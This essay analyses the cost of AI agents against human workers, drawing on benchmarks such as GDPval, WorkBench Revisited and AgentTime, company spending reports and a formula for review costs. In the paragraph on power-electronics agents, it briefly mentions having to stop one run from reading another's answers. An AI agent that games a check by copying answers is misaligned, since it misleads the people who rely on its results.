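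AI agents cost even less for routine office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of them at about 36 cents per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.5% at about 8 cents. Using Fable 5 instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore costs roughly $13 for each additional task completed, which is well worth paying if a failure takes a person an hour to fix. Fable 5 also did something harmful in 1.9% of tasks, such as emailing the wrong person. If fixing such a mistake costs more than about $19 on average, these mistakes cost the employer more than the tokens do.

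Long research tasks cost more, and costs vary widely between models that perform about equally well. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at a mean cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested agents on writing tasks for training other models. Including rejected attempts, each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 in tokens used by the agent writing it. One agent cost 2.3 times as much as another with nearly the same score.

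A model with a lower token price can cost more to use. According to Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*, researchers at three American universities and Microsoft ran models on more than 6,800 tasks, and in 32% of comparisons the model with the lower token price cost more. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which has the lower token price, took nearly 1,000 steps, used $14 of tokens and failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for $1. Google replied that such cost differences average out over many tasks. That helps a company that runs many tasks, but someone with a single task still risks a high bill.

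The cost of running an agent for an hour differs from Ord's hourly cost, which is the cost per hour of human work replaced. *AgentTime* (2026), which tested whether agents can control how long they work, used about 1,700 agent-hours and about $86,000 of model access at list prices, or at most about $50 an hour. But agents usually work faster than people. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, they took 88% less time on tasks that both completed. At that speed, an hour of running time would replace more than eight hours of human work, so $50 per running hour would be about $6 by Ord's measure.

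### Adding review and failed attempts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) shows how much human review changes the comparison. It consists of realistic assignments from 44 occupations, such as preparing a document or a spreadsheet. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5's running cost works out at about 76 cents per task, but another expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt, at a cost of $86.

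In the simplest arrangement, the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is:

cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's running cost, R the cost of review and H the cost of the expert doing the task. The win rate, w, is the share of attempts that graders preferred to a human expert's work. For GPT-5 it was 39%, so the expected cost is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. The expert can instead keep trying the model until an attempt is good enough. The table shows how many times cheaper each approach is than an expert working alone:

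| Model | Win rate | Running cost only | One try, then the expert | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run and the only one that would have lost the employer money. At these costs, a single try saves money only if the win rate exceeds R / H, or about 24%.

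If GPT-5 were free, the saving from a single try would still be 1.18-fold. Halving review time would raise it to 1.37-fold, and a win rate of 60% would raise it to 1.56-fold. Cheaper tokens alone would therefore add almost nothing to the saving on these tasks, so algorithmic progress would save much more by making the output more reliable.

These figures probably understate the savings in some ways. An attempt has to beat an expert's work to count as a success, although an employer might accept something slightly worse. Reviewers also get faster with practice, and the calculation includes no cost for reviewing human work, though many employers review that too. The figures may also overstate the savings, because they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and because every prompt contained the full context that a worker would normally have to find out.

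Newer models succeed more often. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, describes a study in which experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. With *GDPval*'s cost figures, that success rate would reduce costs about 1.7-fold, though the two studies used different tasks and standards of success.

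Thompson points out that a model with a two-thirds success rate may always succeed on some kinds of task and fail on the rest, or it may succeed only some of the time on every kind. An employer that knows which tasks the model always gets right can hand those over without review, which at *GDPval*'s costs would make the saving threefold instead of 1.7-fold. An employer that can't tell in advance has to pay someone to check everything.

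Setting up reliable checks can cost more than running the agent. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an engineering study that ran agents on a small device, electricity was the smallest cost and human labour the largest. For each new type of task, someone had to write and calibrate a verification script, stop one run from reading another's answers and keep records complete enough to audit.

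### Compute bills and payroll

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", which seems at first to contradict these low running costs. Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*, presents the statement as a sign that AI is more expensive than human workers.

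Catanzaro's remark does not show that AI is more expensive than people, which would require comparing the cost of the same task done by each. He compared total spending on compute with total pay. A team can spend more on compute than on pay because it does work that no number of extra employees could do. Deep-learning teams need compute to train and test models, whether or not they also use agents.

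OpenAI's researchers are another extreme case. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that they use about $600 of tokens a day on average. Over 250 working days, that is $150,000, comparable to a professional salary. Someone who used $7,000 every working day would reach $1.75 million. OpenAI supplies its own models, so its real cost may be lower than these figures. The company says its researchers now ship more code and run more experiments.

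According to figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, the top 1% of firms spent about $7,500 per employee a month on AI, while the median firm spent $11.38 (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). At marketing agencies, staff pay still far exceeds spending on AI, according to Digiday's *Inside the complex anatomy of agency AI bills*.

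A company can also far overspend its AI budget while paying much less for AI than for staff. Uber used up its yearly AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, or $18,000 a year (Fortune, 2026). In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of an infrastructure company with about 700 staff considers token costs of $24,000 to $60,000 a year per employee, against cash pay of $200,000 to $400,000 for an engineer. Tokens would then cost 6% to 30% of the engineer's cash pay. Whether they are worth that depends on how much more the engineer gets done.

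Total spending can rise while each task gets cheaper, because:

total spending = cost per task × number of tasks

If the cost per task falls fivefold and a company runs 20 times as many tasks, its bill quadruples. Eric Bradlow of the Wharton School describes this pattern in *Most work doesn't need the Ferrari of AI, Wharton and Accenture find* (Gerut, 2026). He says a job from last year costs less now, but he asks AI to do many things he didn't ask it to do then. Some of the extra use may have little value. ITPro reports that Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after non-engineers ran up costs on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides.

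Bradlow is a co-author of a cost model that Wharton built with Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate the cost of deploying and operating agents. For a company with 100,000 employees and 35 agents, Gerut gives five-year estimates of about $155 million in health care and $520 million in insurance, or about $310 and $1,040 per employee a year. Compute is among the largest of these costs in most industries. The model also classifies more than 90% of the tasks that agents could take over as routine enough for cheaper AI models. All of these figures are estimates rather than records of what companies have paid.

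### Where affordability still matters

For short, routine computer work, running costs rarely decide whether an employer can use AI. An agent that handles an office task for a few cents is already cheaper than a person, so a further tenfold fall in price would change little. The remaining obstacles are occasional errors and the cost of finding them. The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and 55% put agents' reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment (*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, 2026). EY sells advice on agent controls, and the survey did not measure how serious the reported problems were.

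Reliability matters even more for professional assignments that take a person several hours. *GDPval*'s win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, while review remained expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark of realistic work from the University of California, Berkeley, on which agents completed about one task in four. With *GDPval*'s review costs, an agent with that success rate would only just break even, even if it cost almost nothing to run.

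Cost can still limit the use of agents for the hardest work the newest models can do, especially if it needs many attempts or long reasoning. The evidence that this extra cost grows over time is weak, and at the central rate, the falling price of a fixed capability should remove much of it within a year or two. Cost also matters for low-value tasks done in huge numbers, where even a few cents per task may exceed the benefit, and for AI research, where agents add to an already large bill for experiments. In these cases, faster algorithmic progress directly lowers the cost that limits the use of agents. For most other work, it brings parity with human workers closer only if it also makes agents more capable, more reliable or easier to check.
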